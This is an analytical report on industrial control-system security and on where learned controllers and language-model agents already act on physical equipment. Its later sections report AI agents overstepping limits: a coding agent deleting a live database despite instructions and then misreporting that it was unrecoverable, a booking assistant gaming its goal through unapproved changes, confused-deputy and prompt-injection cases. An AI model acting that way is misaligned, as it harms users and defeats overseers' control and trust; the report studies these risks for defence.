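Segmentation can contain a worm or intruder that has already got in. At Davis-Besse, the worm flooded the plant network but didn't affect the reactor's protection functions. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) reports that similar intrusions were slower, noisier and easier to manage at sites with a defensible architecture. Dragos, an industrial security company that investigates incidents and sells network monitoring, sees many intrusions, but mostly at sites where something has already gone wrong.

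Most figures on segmentation measure how often it is missing. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 81% of the company's site assessments found poor separation between IT and OT. Another vendor, Forescout, examined 47,700 network segments. *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026) reports that these came from 209 organisations. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that only 13% of the segments with any OT devices contained nothing else.

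The 13% figure comes from a strict test, which the water tank's zone could fail simply because the operator's screen runs on an ordinary office computer. A security camera beside a PLC is harder to justify. Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (2026) describes games consoles and connected cars on industrial, hospital and commercial networks, but tens of thousands is well under 1% of the more than 45 million devices the vendor examined.

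A well-planned division between networks can also fail at a device connected to both. In the Polish attacks, a cellular router at a wind farm met all the grid operator's requirements, but nobody had set any for its administrative interface, according to CERT Polska. The router therefore linked the grid operator's private network to a part of the farm's network managed by a firewall that the attackers already controlled.

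Shared computers cause the same problem inside a plant. A company might put its operator screens, alarm software and data historian in three separate zones but run all three as virtual machines on one physical host. Dragos has seen ransomware lock such hosts, which leaves operators unable to see or control equipment that is still in working order. The network diagram would show three separate zones, but a calculation of the risk that all three fail together would have to include the shared host as a common cause.

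Owners also have to trust their segmentation to benefit from it. Colonial might have kept its pipeline running if its managers had tested the pipeline controls' separation from the office network and trusted it.

### Remote access

Many sites rely on a virtual private network (VPN), a jump host, or both to keep strangers out. A VPN is an encrypted connection into a site, and a jump host is a computer that people must log in to before they can reach anything else there. In 73% of the incidents that Dragos has investigated, somebody had compromised the login details for a VPN or jump host.

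Surveys support this. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, an account of SANS's 2025 survey, reports that half the incidents began with unauthorised external access, often through a contractor's maintenance connection. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on such access. In SANS's 2026 survey, 31% of incidents involved compromised credentials that worked on both IT and OT, and the same share involved ransomware. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports 696 respondents and seven sponsors: Acronis, Claroty, Corsha, Dispel, Dragos, Fortinet and OPSWAT. Several of the sponsors sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

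These figures are good evidence that remote access is a common way in, but much weaker evidence of how well any particular control works, because nobody has published the number of similar sites that had strict controls and no intrusion. The usual advice is to list every connection, switch each one on only when somebody needs it, and require a second proof of identity besides the password. This costs little by the standards of industrial equipment, so it is worth doing even on indirect evidence.

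The Polish sites lacked that second proof of identity. SecurityWeek also reports that the same devices served as firewall and VPN. An owner could have counted segmentation and control of remote access as two separate safeguards, but an intruder who took over one of these devices got past both.

### Monitoring

Dragos has published at least three figures for how many sites can see their own OT traffic.

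| Dragos source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| *OT Threat Landscape 2026* | Fewer than 10% | Estimated share of OT networks worldwide with meaningful monitoring |
| *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* | 30% | OT networks that "have visibility" |
| *Launched* | 46% | Site assessments that found adequate monitoring |

All three figures could be right, since sites that pay for an assessment probably take security more seriously than most. But the figures aren't interchangeable, and the lowest is an estimate from a company that sells monitoring. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 13% of respondents to SANS's 2026 survey claimed full visibility across IT and OT. Full visibility is a demanding standard, and Dragos also sponsored that survey. It seems safe to conclude that most sites can't see much of their own OT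 traffic, but the exact share is uncertain.

About 30% of Dragos' investigations in 2025 began because somebody noticed the process behaving oddly, and many of those sites had never collected the data needed to tell whether an intruder was responsible. Dragos also found that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an odd event should lead to a cyber investigation. The smaller Polish heat plant, where staff blamed a contractor, fits this pattern.

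Two comparisons suggest that monitoring shortens incidents. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, against 42 days across the industry. In a survey by Honeywell, which sells automation and security products, 42% of the affected organisations with stronger visibility of their equipment were down for six hours or less, compared with 25% of those with weaker visibility (Hinton).

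Neither comparison isolates the effect of monitoring. A company that can afford comprehensive monitoring probably also has more security staff and better backups, and either could shorten an outage. Monitoring very likely accounts for some of the difference, but a buyer shouldn't expect to cut 42 days to 5 by installing it.

Installing monitoring doesn't guarantee detection either. In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests, testers hired to act as intruders misused legitimate tools without setting off an alert. In SANS's 2026 survey, dedicated OT monitoring found 38% of the reported incidents, IT perimeter tools 31%, and human operators 20%. These shares leave out incidents that nobody noticed. The share of organisations reporting an incident rose from 22% to 34% in a year, but the rise is hard to interpret because better monitoring would raise that figure even if attacks stayed constant.

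### Running by hand

SANS asked its 696 respondents whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

Security executives were far more confident. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that every leader who answered a separate SANS survey expected operations to continue if attackers fully compromised the office IT. 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the executives were asked about losing the office network, which is a milder problem than losing central control. There were also fewer executives, though SANS doesn't say how many. Still, the leaders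 reported that 83% of their incident drills required the office IT security team to attend, while only 58% required the plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the manual controls.

An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. Having such a plan is much easier than sustaining full production by hand for two days, so the fall from 56% to 15% does not show a collapse.

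Staffing is a large part of the difficulty of manual operation. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. The water company with forty tanks could run one of them by hand for months, but if even ten sites needed constant attention, it would need over 40 people who knew how to run them. The crews at Maroochy couldn't keep up, whereas the Ukrainian crews in 2015 had a simpler job because a breaker stays closed once someone closes it.

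Stopping a process by hand, as the operators did at Browns Ferry, is usually easier than running it by hand. But a waterworks, or a heating plant in winter, can't safely stay shut down for long, so being able to run the process by hand matters most at these sites.

Testing recovery plans seems to help. Among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and fully included control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are only expectations, and Hinton cites research by the data-recovery company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned. Testing could also lengthen estimates, by showing people that their first ones were too hopeful.

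Reliance on a few people's knowledge is another constraint, since 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Many of the 40% would get an answer from a drill held with the central computers switched off and those key people on holiday. Plants that can't safely risk an interruption would have to rehearse one section at a time.

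## Where do AI systems already control physical equipment?

Until 2022, operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, adjusted two valves on one distillation column by hand about every 15 minutes because the automatic controls couldn't adjust them well enough. A learned controller then took over the valves and was still running them in 2026. It has grade three authority on the scale because it can change settings, but only within limits.

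Few public examples have reached that grade. The table sorts the clearest ones, along with typical uses at the two lower grades.

| Grade | System | Type of AI | What it may change | Limits | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspections at New York utilities, 2026 | Various | Nothing | Staff decide what to do | Earlier warning of equipment problems | The utilities |
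| 2 | Decision support at the Texas grid operator, 2025 | Machine learning | Nothing directly | Operators decide | Faster, better-informed decisions | The grid operator |
| 3 | Google data-centre cooling, 2018 | Neural networks | Cooling settings | Two sets of constraints, human override | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | The owner, which also built it |
| 3 | ENEOS Materials distillation column, from 2022 | Reinforcement learning | Two valves | Fixed rules, existing alarms and interlocks | 40% less steam than under manual control | The vendor and the owner |
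| 3 | Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | Several reinforcement-learning controllers | Operation of one gas-cleaning unit | Safety functions of the existing plant | 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | The vendor |

All three systems at grade three are learned controllers with a narrow set of outputs, and none is a language-model agent. No owner appears to have announced a grade-four system, one that could rewrite the control logic of running equipment.

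### Forecasts and advice on the grid

Utilities mostly use AI to make forecasts and inspect equipment. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, adds load and weather forecasts and managing vegetation near power lines. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation. Mistakes in this work can matter, since untrimmed trees helped start the 2003 blackout, but they cause harm only when people rely on them.

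Two other uses in the same collection are harder to grade: demand response, in which customers use less electricity when supplies are tight, and the coordination of many small power sources. Software that predicts how much electricity customers could save during a heatwave only reads data. If it also switches off their water heaters, it has write access to thousands of small actuators, and a single bad decision could affect all of them at once.

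ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes grade-two software that gives operators real-time recommendations. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding, through the Genesis Mission programme, more tools to support operators.

Language models may not yet give reliable advice on this work. EPRI, an American electric power research institute, tested them on questions that utility staff face daily. The models' accuracy could fall below 50% on open-ended questions about realistic situations, according to Utility Dive. Newer models may well score higher, but a utility would have to test the model it planned to use.

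New York's Public Service Commission is one of the first American regulators to ask for a full list of such uses. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes the inquiry the commission opened on 17 September. The commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. Its concerns included hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Its chairman said some of the AI work had already benefited New Yorkers.

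New York's order on utilities' AI use defines an AI system broadly enough to cover both a demand forecast and a controller that moves valves. Utilities must therefore say what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must report twice a year. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

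An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and for what reasons. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but industrial control systems have had similar gaps in their records. Maroochy's control system kept no log of commands, and the Polish heat plant lost its controllers' logs when staff reset them.

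Missing records would be a bigger problem with a language model than with a PLC, because investigators who gave the model the same input again might not get the same answer.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google started at grade two in 2016, with an AI system that recommended cooling settings to its data-centre operators, who decided whether to apply them. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work. Other grade-two systems will probably face the same pressure to automate, because entering good recommendations by hand all day is tedious.

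The 2018 version took over that work. Every five minutes it sent readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud, where neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chose the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints and sent it back to the data centre. The local control system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

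Gamble and Gao list eight safety measures. The right-hand column gives the problem that each one seems meant to solve.

| Safety measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Discarding actions in which the AI has low confidence | Conditions the model has seldom seen |
| Checking each action in the cloud and again on site | A proposal that breaks a known limit |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost or stale connection |
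| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | An approved action that turns out badly |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | AI control that has broken a constraint |
| Smooth transfer during a switch | Sudden changes that disturb the equipment |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Periods without AI control |
| Human override at any time | Trouble that the software misses |

The eight layers are not independent of one another. The AI estimates its own confidence, so a model that is confident but wrong passes that check. The on-site check is stronger because it runs separately from the cloud model. But both checks would miss a danger that nobody had written down as a constraint, and would probably accept a false reading from a faulty sensor.

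Google reported that when autonomous control began, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. Meanwhile, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. More data may well explain much of the improvement, but a comparison with past performance also reflects changes in weather, equipment and computing load. The saving applies only to cooling, so if cooling took a fifth of a site's electricity, a 30% saving would cut the total by 6%.

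Google limited the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Any owner of a grade-three system has the same incentive to relax its limits, since limits that exclude dangerous settings usually also exclude some profitable ones.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The column at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its operators had to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and the control-system maker Yokogawa automated this task.

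The team used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, is scored on the results, and learns to prefer actions that score well. Trying out valve positions on a working column would have been expensive and possibly dangerous, so the team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there. Engineers sent the controller back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

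The controller first ran the column directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days (840 hours), nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments over the same period.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and had lasted almost a year when the two companies announced formal adoption in March 2023. According to Yokogawa (2023), the controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant. Maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. The figure covers only that steam, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must have been smaller.

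In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems. That period must include the trial, because the company didn't formally adopt the controller until 2023.

A controller with no recorded failures can still have a fairly high failure rate. If failures happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when *r* × *T* is about 3. By that standard, 35 days without a failure couldn't rule out an average of one every 12 days, and four years without a failure can't rule out an average of one every 16 months. That much evidence may be enough for a controller with independent protection behind it, but it is far too little for using the controller as the protection, since engineers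 expect a safety system to prevent accidents for centuries.

ENEOS designed the project with this in mind, and Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what the controller may do, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic shutdown functions) stayed in service, and operators can return to conventional control.

All of these results come from the vendor, Yokogawa, and its customer, ENEOS, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. ENEOS's decision to keep using the controller is some evidence in its favour, since ENEOS would bear the cost of spoiled product. But ENEOS also chose the process carefully, looking for one with useful data and a clear aim that still needed frequent manual work, and it left conventional controls in place where they worked well. In 2023 it said it would look into using the AI on other processes,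 but the 2026 account still covers only one column.

### The gas plant at Fadhili

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Several controllers using the same learning algorithm jointly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Such a unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and uses steam to clean the solution for reuse.

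Using several controllers makes the problem harder. If one reduced the flow of amine to save amine and another heated the solution less to save steam, the two changes together could leave too much acid gas in the product, even if each was harmless alone. Yokogawa designed the controllers to work together, trained them in a simulator and evaluated their reliability before connecting them to the plant's control system. This connection let it use the existing safety functions. It introduced the controllers in three phases, and by the end of the third they ran the core of the process.

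In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%. Yokogawa also reported a more stable process and much less manual work, but gave no figures for either. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time, and the announcement gives neither the baseline nor the length of the measurement period. The savings are plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the Japanese column, which had at least a year of operation behind it.

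Yokogawa calls its controllers "autonomous control AI agents", so readers of a headline about AI agents running a Saudi gas plant could easily think, wrongly, that language models were in charge.

### Deciding when to restart equipment

Restarting equipment is riskier than adjusting a valve. At the Hatch nuclear plant, restarting one office computer caused a reactor to shut down. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an experimental agent to decide when a restart is worthwhile during an intrusion. This agent was also trained with reinforcement learning and is not a language model.

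*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent on a test network that imitates an industrial site with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. It chooses based on six counts of network traffic, taken over 30-second periods.

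The agent can't see an intruder directly, so its most successful version keeps a running estimate of how far an intrusion has progressed. Suppose it puts the chance that a computer is compromised at 5%, and then sees heavy traffic that occurs in 60% of periods when this is true and 10% when it isn't. The new estimate is:

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only one computer in 10,000 were compromised, the same traffic would raise the estimate to just 0.06%, and nearly every restart it prompted would be of a healthy computer. Every simulated episode includes an attacker, but a real plant may go years without one. An agent trained on these episodes could restart healthy equipment far too often unless its developers correct for the difference.

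Le and Stadler collected about 40,000 traffic measurements over 14 days. They measured only how traffic varies with the attacker's actions, because covering every possible state of the network would have taken about 100 million measurements, or some 95 years at the same pace. Their best agent performed almost as well as one that could see everything, but its estimates relied on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real defender wouldn't have.

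The agent learned without any requirement to keep the process safe, although a reset can interrupt industrial operations. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work and plan to test the approach on an industrial testbed.

### How far language-model agents have come

Language-model agents can already run a small simulated factory. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes one modelled on a real demonstration line that places wooden blocks on plates. The agents moved plates along a conveyor, inserted blocks, inspected the result and sent it for delivery or recycling. Before each decision, a separate program removed physically impossible actions from their options.

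Three arrangements of agents each attempted each of nine tasks ten times. All three completed the five simplest tasks every time. Across all nine, the success rate was 93% for a single agent in charge of everything, 93% for module agents that sent messages to one another, and 87% for a central agent directing the others. Results were much weaker on the three tasks with hidden faults.

| Hidden fault | Single agent | Agents messaging one another | Central agent directing others |
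|---|---|---|---|
| Every block in one module is defective | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| A module reports success but places no blocks | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| The conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 40% | 50% | 100% |

On these three tasks alone, the averages are 80%, 80% and 63%. The last two faults resemble the water tank's stuck sensor, because the equipment gives false information. Conventional programs can't handle such a fault unless somebody foresaw it, so even the partial successes are impressive. But no arrangement was reliable on all three tasks. When the central agent failed on the defective blocks, it cycled between assembly and inspection for about 17 minutes until time ran out. On a real production line, such a loop could waste material and wear out equipment.

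Köhle and colleagues used a fairly small model that could run on one local graphics processor, and a stronger one might do better. They also cite earlier projects in which language models operated real machines, including a shop floor where each machine had its own agent. For their own factory, they suggest that agents could instead write production programs, test them in simulation and submit them to an engineer for approval. This would use the agents' flexibility without giving them write access to running machines.

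Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey work on language models that supervise power grids, vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Across this research, the model usually acts as a slow supervisor that changes targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller handles the fast work. Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the model as a disturbance to that controller. If the controller's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the target, then

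change in output ≤ *L* × error in target

Each millimetre of error in the water tank's set point changes the pump speed by half a percentage point, so a 40 mm error immediately changes it by 20 percentage points. The formula is reassuring only if the error is small. Du and Chan assume that large errors are rare, but a language model can occasionally be very wrong, so capping the damage would require fixed limits on the set point. They call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

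General models also move robots. Some can turn an instruction and a camera image into motor commands. Du and Chan include these models because, they say, text-only models rarely move physical hardware on their own. With robots, the separation between a slow supervisor and a fast controller can become less clear, since the model's output may itself be a movement.

### Does any language-model agent run critical equipment unsupervised?

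No publicly known language-model agent appears to have unsupervised write access to critical equipment. The closest well-documented example is Joo and Kim's air-handling experiment in South Korea, where language-model agents changed set points on real equipment, but in a test plant and with a runtime check screening every command. The physical machines in the earlier manufacturing projects were not critical infrastructure either.

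The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exist, because companies announce deployments that save money, and few utilities outside New York have to list their other deployments. A language-model agent could also gain write access without anyone planning it. If an engineer installs one on the workstation used to program the site's PLCs, and it runs with the engineer's permissions, it may be able to change control logic even though its only task is to write reports. An inventory that lists AI systems by purpose would not show this access, so New York's utilities would need to record what each system has permission to change.

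## What does the history predict about AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

A language-model agent can gain the ability to reprogram controllers only because someone installed it on the wrong workstation. Like the water company's modem, such an agent was a convenience for one task and opened a path that nobody had assessed. The history of OT suggests six predictions about how agents will enter plants. The table compares them with public evidence from 2025 and 2026. "Supported" means the predicted pattern is already visible at the sites where agents would work. "Partly supported" means the conditions for the pattern exist but few agents have been involved. "Untested" means no public case could confirm or refute the prediction.

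| Prediction | Earlier parallel | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access grows from reading to writing | Data links that also accepted commands | Partly supported | The software allows it, but few plants are known to use it |
| Connections spread before authentication does | Modbus on office networks | Partly supported | Agents can command devices that don't check the sender, but nobody has counted how many do |
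| Trust passes through vendors and shared accounts | The consultant's data line at Davis-Besse | Partly supported | Common in recent OT incidents, mostly hypothetical for agents |
| Routine acts have unrecorded physical effects | The office update at Hatch | Untested | The known cases are in IT |
| Monitoring arrives late | Maroochy's missing command log | Supported | Few sites can see what happens at the levels where agents would act |
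| Binding rules follow incidents | Pipeline rules after the Colonial shutdown | Untested | There has been no public accident for a rule to follow |

Some of these predictions are easy to get right. Security tends to lag behind convenience in most new technology, so late monitoring is weak evidence that OT is an especially good guide to AI agents. The two predictions about physical effects and binding rules could more easily prove wrong, but nobody can test them yet.

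### From reading to writing

Most AI agents in plants still only monitor and advise. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes current deployments as early investigations in which agents flag unusual patterns and an operator decides what to do. An agent might notice that a machine fails after a certain number of cycles rather than months, and recommend a new maintenance schedule. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents next to test changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, and eventually to update control logic themselves. Both work for a company that builds control systems, so they have an interest in agents being used this way. But the AI systems for Google's cooling and the ENEOS distillation column have already gone from advising operators to controlling the equipment, each within a few years.

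The software that would let language-model agents do the same is arriving. Much of it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives a language model a uniform way to use outside tools. In September 2025 Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the Ignition supervisory platform, announced an MCP module that would give AI systems access to plant data, configuration management and design tools. Its chief executive said the module would make it "trivially easy" to build such connections. An early-access version was available by 13 February 2026, according to a post by paul-griffith (2026) in the company's forum thread *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?*

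Another developer's open-source connector for Ignition, listed on Glama, lets an agent read live values once the user supplies a login, but disables live writing by default. *IndustriConnect* (2026) describes research adapters for three industrial communication standards, including Modbus. These adapters also block writing unless a setting allows it. One of the paper's simulated plants has eight sensor values that an agent can only read and six actuator values that it can also change.

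Blocking writes by default is sensible, but changing a setting is enough to let an agent go from reading data to commanding equipment, whereas the water company had to order a modem or run a cable. An engineer could make the change in a minute to try something out and then forget to reverse it. There is no public data on how often plants have enabled writes, so the prediction is only partly supported.

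### Who sent the command?

The secure version of Modbus TCP appeared only in 2018, 39 years after the original Modbus protocol, and is little used. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) notes that IEC 61158, the international standard that includes ordinary Modbus TCP, doesn't cover the secure version. Most Modbus controllers therefore can't distinguish an agent's command from the operator's.

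Before sending a value, the Modbus adapter in *IndustriConnect* checks that it is between 0 and 65,535, the range that one Modbus storage location can hold. This prevents the device from garbling a number that is too large. An agent could still ask for a water level of 65,000 mm, or 65 metres, so somebody who knows the tank would have to add the tank's own limits.

Authentication can also fail between the agent and the connector. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about secret keys that never change or that several agents share, because anyone who steals such a key can act as a trusted agent. The installation example for the open-source Ignition connector signs in with the username "admin", although the tools it enables can only read. A careful user would replace this placeholder, but many serial converters still have their default passwords.

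Shared accounts and outside suppliers are already a common weakness in OT. Hinton reports that shared logins played a part in many of the incidents in SANS's 2026 survey, and that 24% involved an exploited firewall or other device at the network's edge. In the 2025 survey, 31% of organisations had no central list of their remote access points, according to a summary by Dragos (2025). Those organisations would already have trouble saying which vendors can reach their equipment, before any vendor adds an agent.

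The evidence about agents themselves is mostly hypothetical. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid delays, and other agents come to rely on its output. An intruder who takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses then gains all the agent's permissions, and in the logs the intruder's actions look like the agent's normal work. The scenario is plausible, since the worm at Davis-Besse also came in through a trusted supplier.

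### Unintended damage in IT

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live business database. Jason Lemkin, an investor testing the agent, said he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

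A smaller case involved a gym in Australia. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. Australia's cyber agency said the case highlighted the risk of specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

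In both cases, a rule was stated or intended but not enforced. Replit's agent had permission to change the database, and Lemkin had only asked it not to. The gym presumably meant its booking window to apply to everyone, but its software didn't enforce it. Similarly, a plant owner who writes "never exceed 750 mm" in an agent's instructions hasn't prevented the agent from exceeding that level. Older controllers typically have the same weakness as the gym's software, because they carry out any well-formed command.

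These two cases don't show how often agents cause damage, because a deleted database makes the news and thousands of uneventful sessions don't. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) had several recent incidents to draw on by late August 2026, but nobody knew how many sessions lay behind them. Both agents also had far more freedom than an agent that may adjust only one set point, and neither system had a backup safeguard like a float switch. A well-designed plant would be safer in these respects, but it would be worse off in another, because Lemkin could restore his data and a plant can't recover water that has spilled from a tank.

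The prediction about unrecorded effects also concerns a different kind of mistake. The engineer at Hatch did what he meant to do, and the harm came from a dependency he didn't know about. By contrast, deleting a database or removing somebody from a waiting list is harmful in itself. A case in which an agent stopped a machine by making an apparently harmless change, such as restarting an office computer, would test the prediction, but no such case is public.

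Agents could even reduce this hazard. Krans and Idzikowski give the example of a new welder whose electrical noise occasionally makes another machine on the production line fail. The evidence is in the plant's data, but an operator may take a long time to connect the two events. An agent that reads the data from both machines might find the link much sooner, without needing write access.

### Monitoring and rules

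Agents with write access would act where organisations have the least visibility into their control systems. In the 2025 survey by SANS, only about one in eight organisations could fully see every stage of an attack on these systems. Monitoring was strongest at Purdue level 3 and dropped sharply at the operator screens and controllers below it, where an agent's set points would take effect. Only 10% reported full visibility at level 2, according to Dragos. The situation doesn't seem to be improving quickly, since Zorz reports that detection became slower in 2026. In the same survey, the share of incidents that affected safety nearly doubled to 13%.

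An agent's mistakes could also be misclassified. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, many incidents are labeled "IT-only" because they occurred on Windows computers, even though those computers ran supervisory software or served as engineering workstations. A language-model agent would often run on such a computer, so the plant's engineers might never hear about its mistakes.

Even a complete log may not help operators much. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, and that agents can start other agents in ways operators don't always see. The survey figures measure how well owners monitor their networks and don't measure agents directly. They still support this prediction, because owners who can't see the commands sent to their controllers can't see the ones an agent sends either.

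Regulation seems to speed up monitoring. In 2025, 72% of SANS's respondents had increased spending on logging, monitoring and detection because of regulations. If binding rules for agents come late, monitoring of them will probably come late too.

New York has given a small sign that rules may not wait for an accident this time. It ordered its utilities to list their uses of AI when no accident involving an agent at a utility was publicly known, although an inventory doesn't limit what an agent may do. In guidance published in May 2026, about three months before the gym case, the six agencies also told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. But early guidance is weak evidence that binding rules will come sooner, because official warnings about SCADA also came early and the binding rules still lagged.

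### Where the comparison fails

Linking industrial control systems to IT networks gave more people and programs a way to send commands to a controller. An AI agent also decides which commands to send. Several of the older lessons depend on a person or a fixed program making that decision, so they apply poorly to agents.

A network boundary does little against an agent that has valid permission. The waterworks' firewall can reject a stranger's laptop, but the agent's command comes from an approved computer, under an approved account and in the right format, so the firewall lets it through as designed. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can change files throughout a company. When someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted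 program that does something for a person who lacks the authority to do it. Abuse of trusted access isn't new, but a person may be able to misuse an agent just by sending it a request, whereas the contractor at Maroochy needed years of experience and the installer's equipment.

A false sensor reading can make a PLC run a pump for too long, but it can't change the PLC's program. A language-model agent receives its orders, the sensor values and last week's maintenance notes as one stream of text, so it can mistake data for instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, but an honest note can also cause trouble. If a technician writes "ignore the low-level alarm on tank 7 until Friday", a colleague will understand which Friday is meant, but an agent that finds the note a month later may think it means the coming Friday.

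This weakens one of the more useful distinctions in OT security. Owners have treated links that only bring information into a system as much safer than links that carry commands. But once an agent with write access reads that information, any text arriving over the link could influence what it does to the equipment. The water company's list of conduits would have to include the maintenance log, suppliers' manuals and perhaps the weather forecast. The agencies say that controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

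Another problem is that an agent can meet its goal in a way its operators didn't intend. An agent told to prevent high-level alarms could keep the tank nearly empty, or raise the alarm threshold if it had permission to. A PLC programmed to hold the level at 650 mm can fail to do so, but it can't find an unexpected way to succeed. Learned controllers can have the same flaw as agents when the scores used to train them leave something out. People also meet targets in unintended ways, as when generating companies apparently kept down their compliance costs by reporting no critical assets. Agents therefore differ most from conventional automation, which is what most plant safeguards were built around.

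An agent can also change when nobody at the plant has touched it, whereas a PLC's behaviour changes only when someone loads a new program. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an OT site because it got stuck in the IT part. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version with the same name completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If a vendor made an update of that size overnight, a plant's earlier tests would no longer describe the agent it was running.

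A model that runs many sites can also make the same mistake at all of them at once. Suppose the water company has 40 tanks, each with its own operator, and on one unusual night each operator has a 2% chance of choosing a dangerous set point. On average, 0.8 tanks get a dangerous set point. If the operators' mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more tanks get one is about 1 in 200 million. Now suppose one model with the same 2% chance of error runs all 40 tanks, and whatever misleads it at one tank misleads it at all of them. The average is still 0.8, but there is now a 2% chance that all 40 tanks get a dangerous set point at once, far more than the company's crews could handle.

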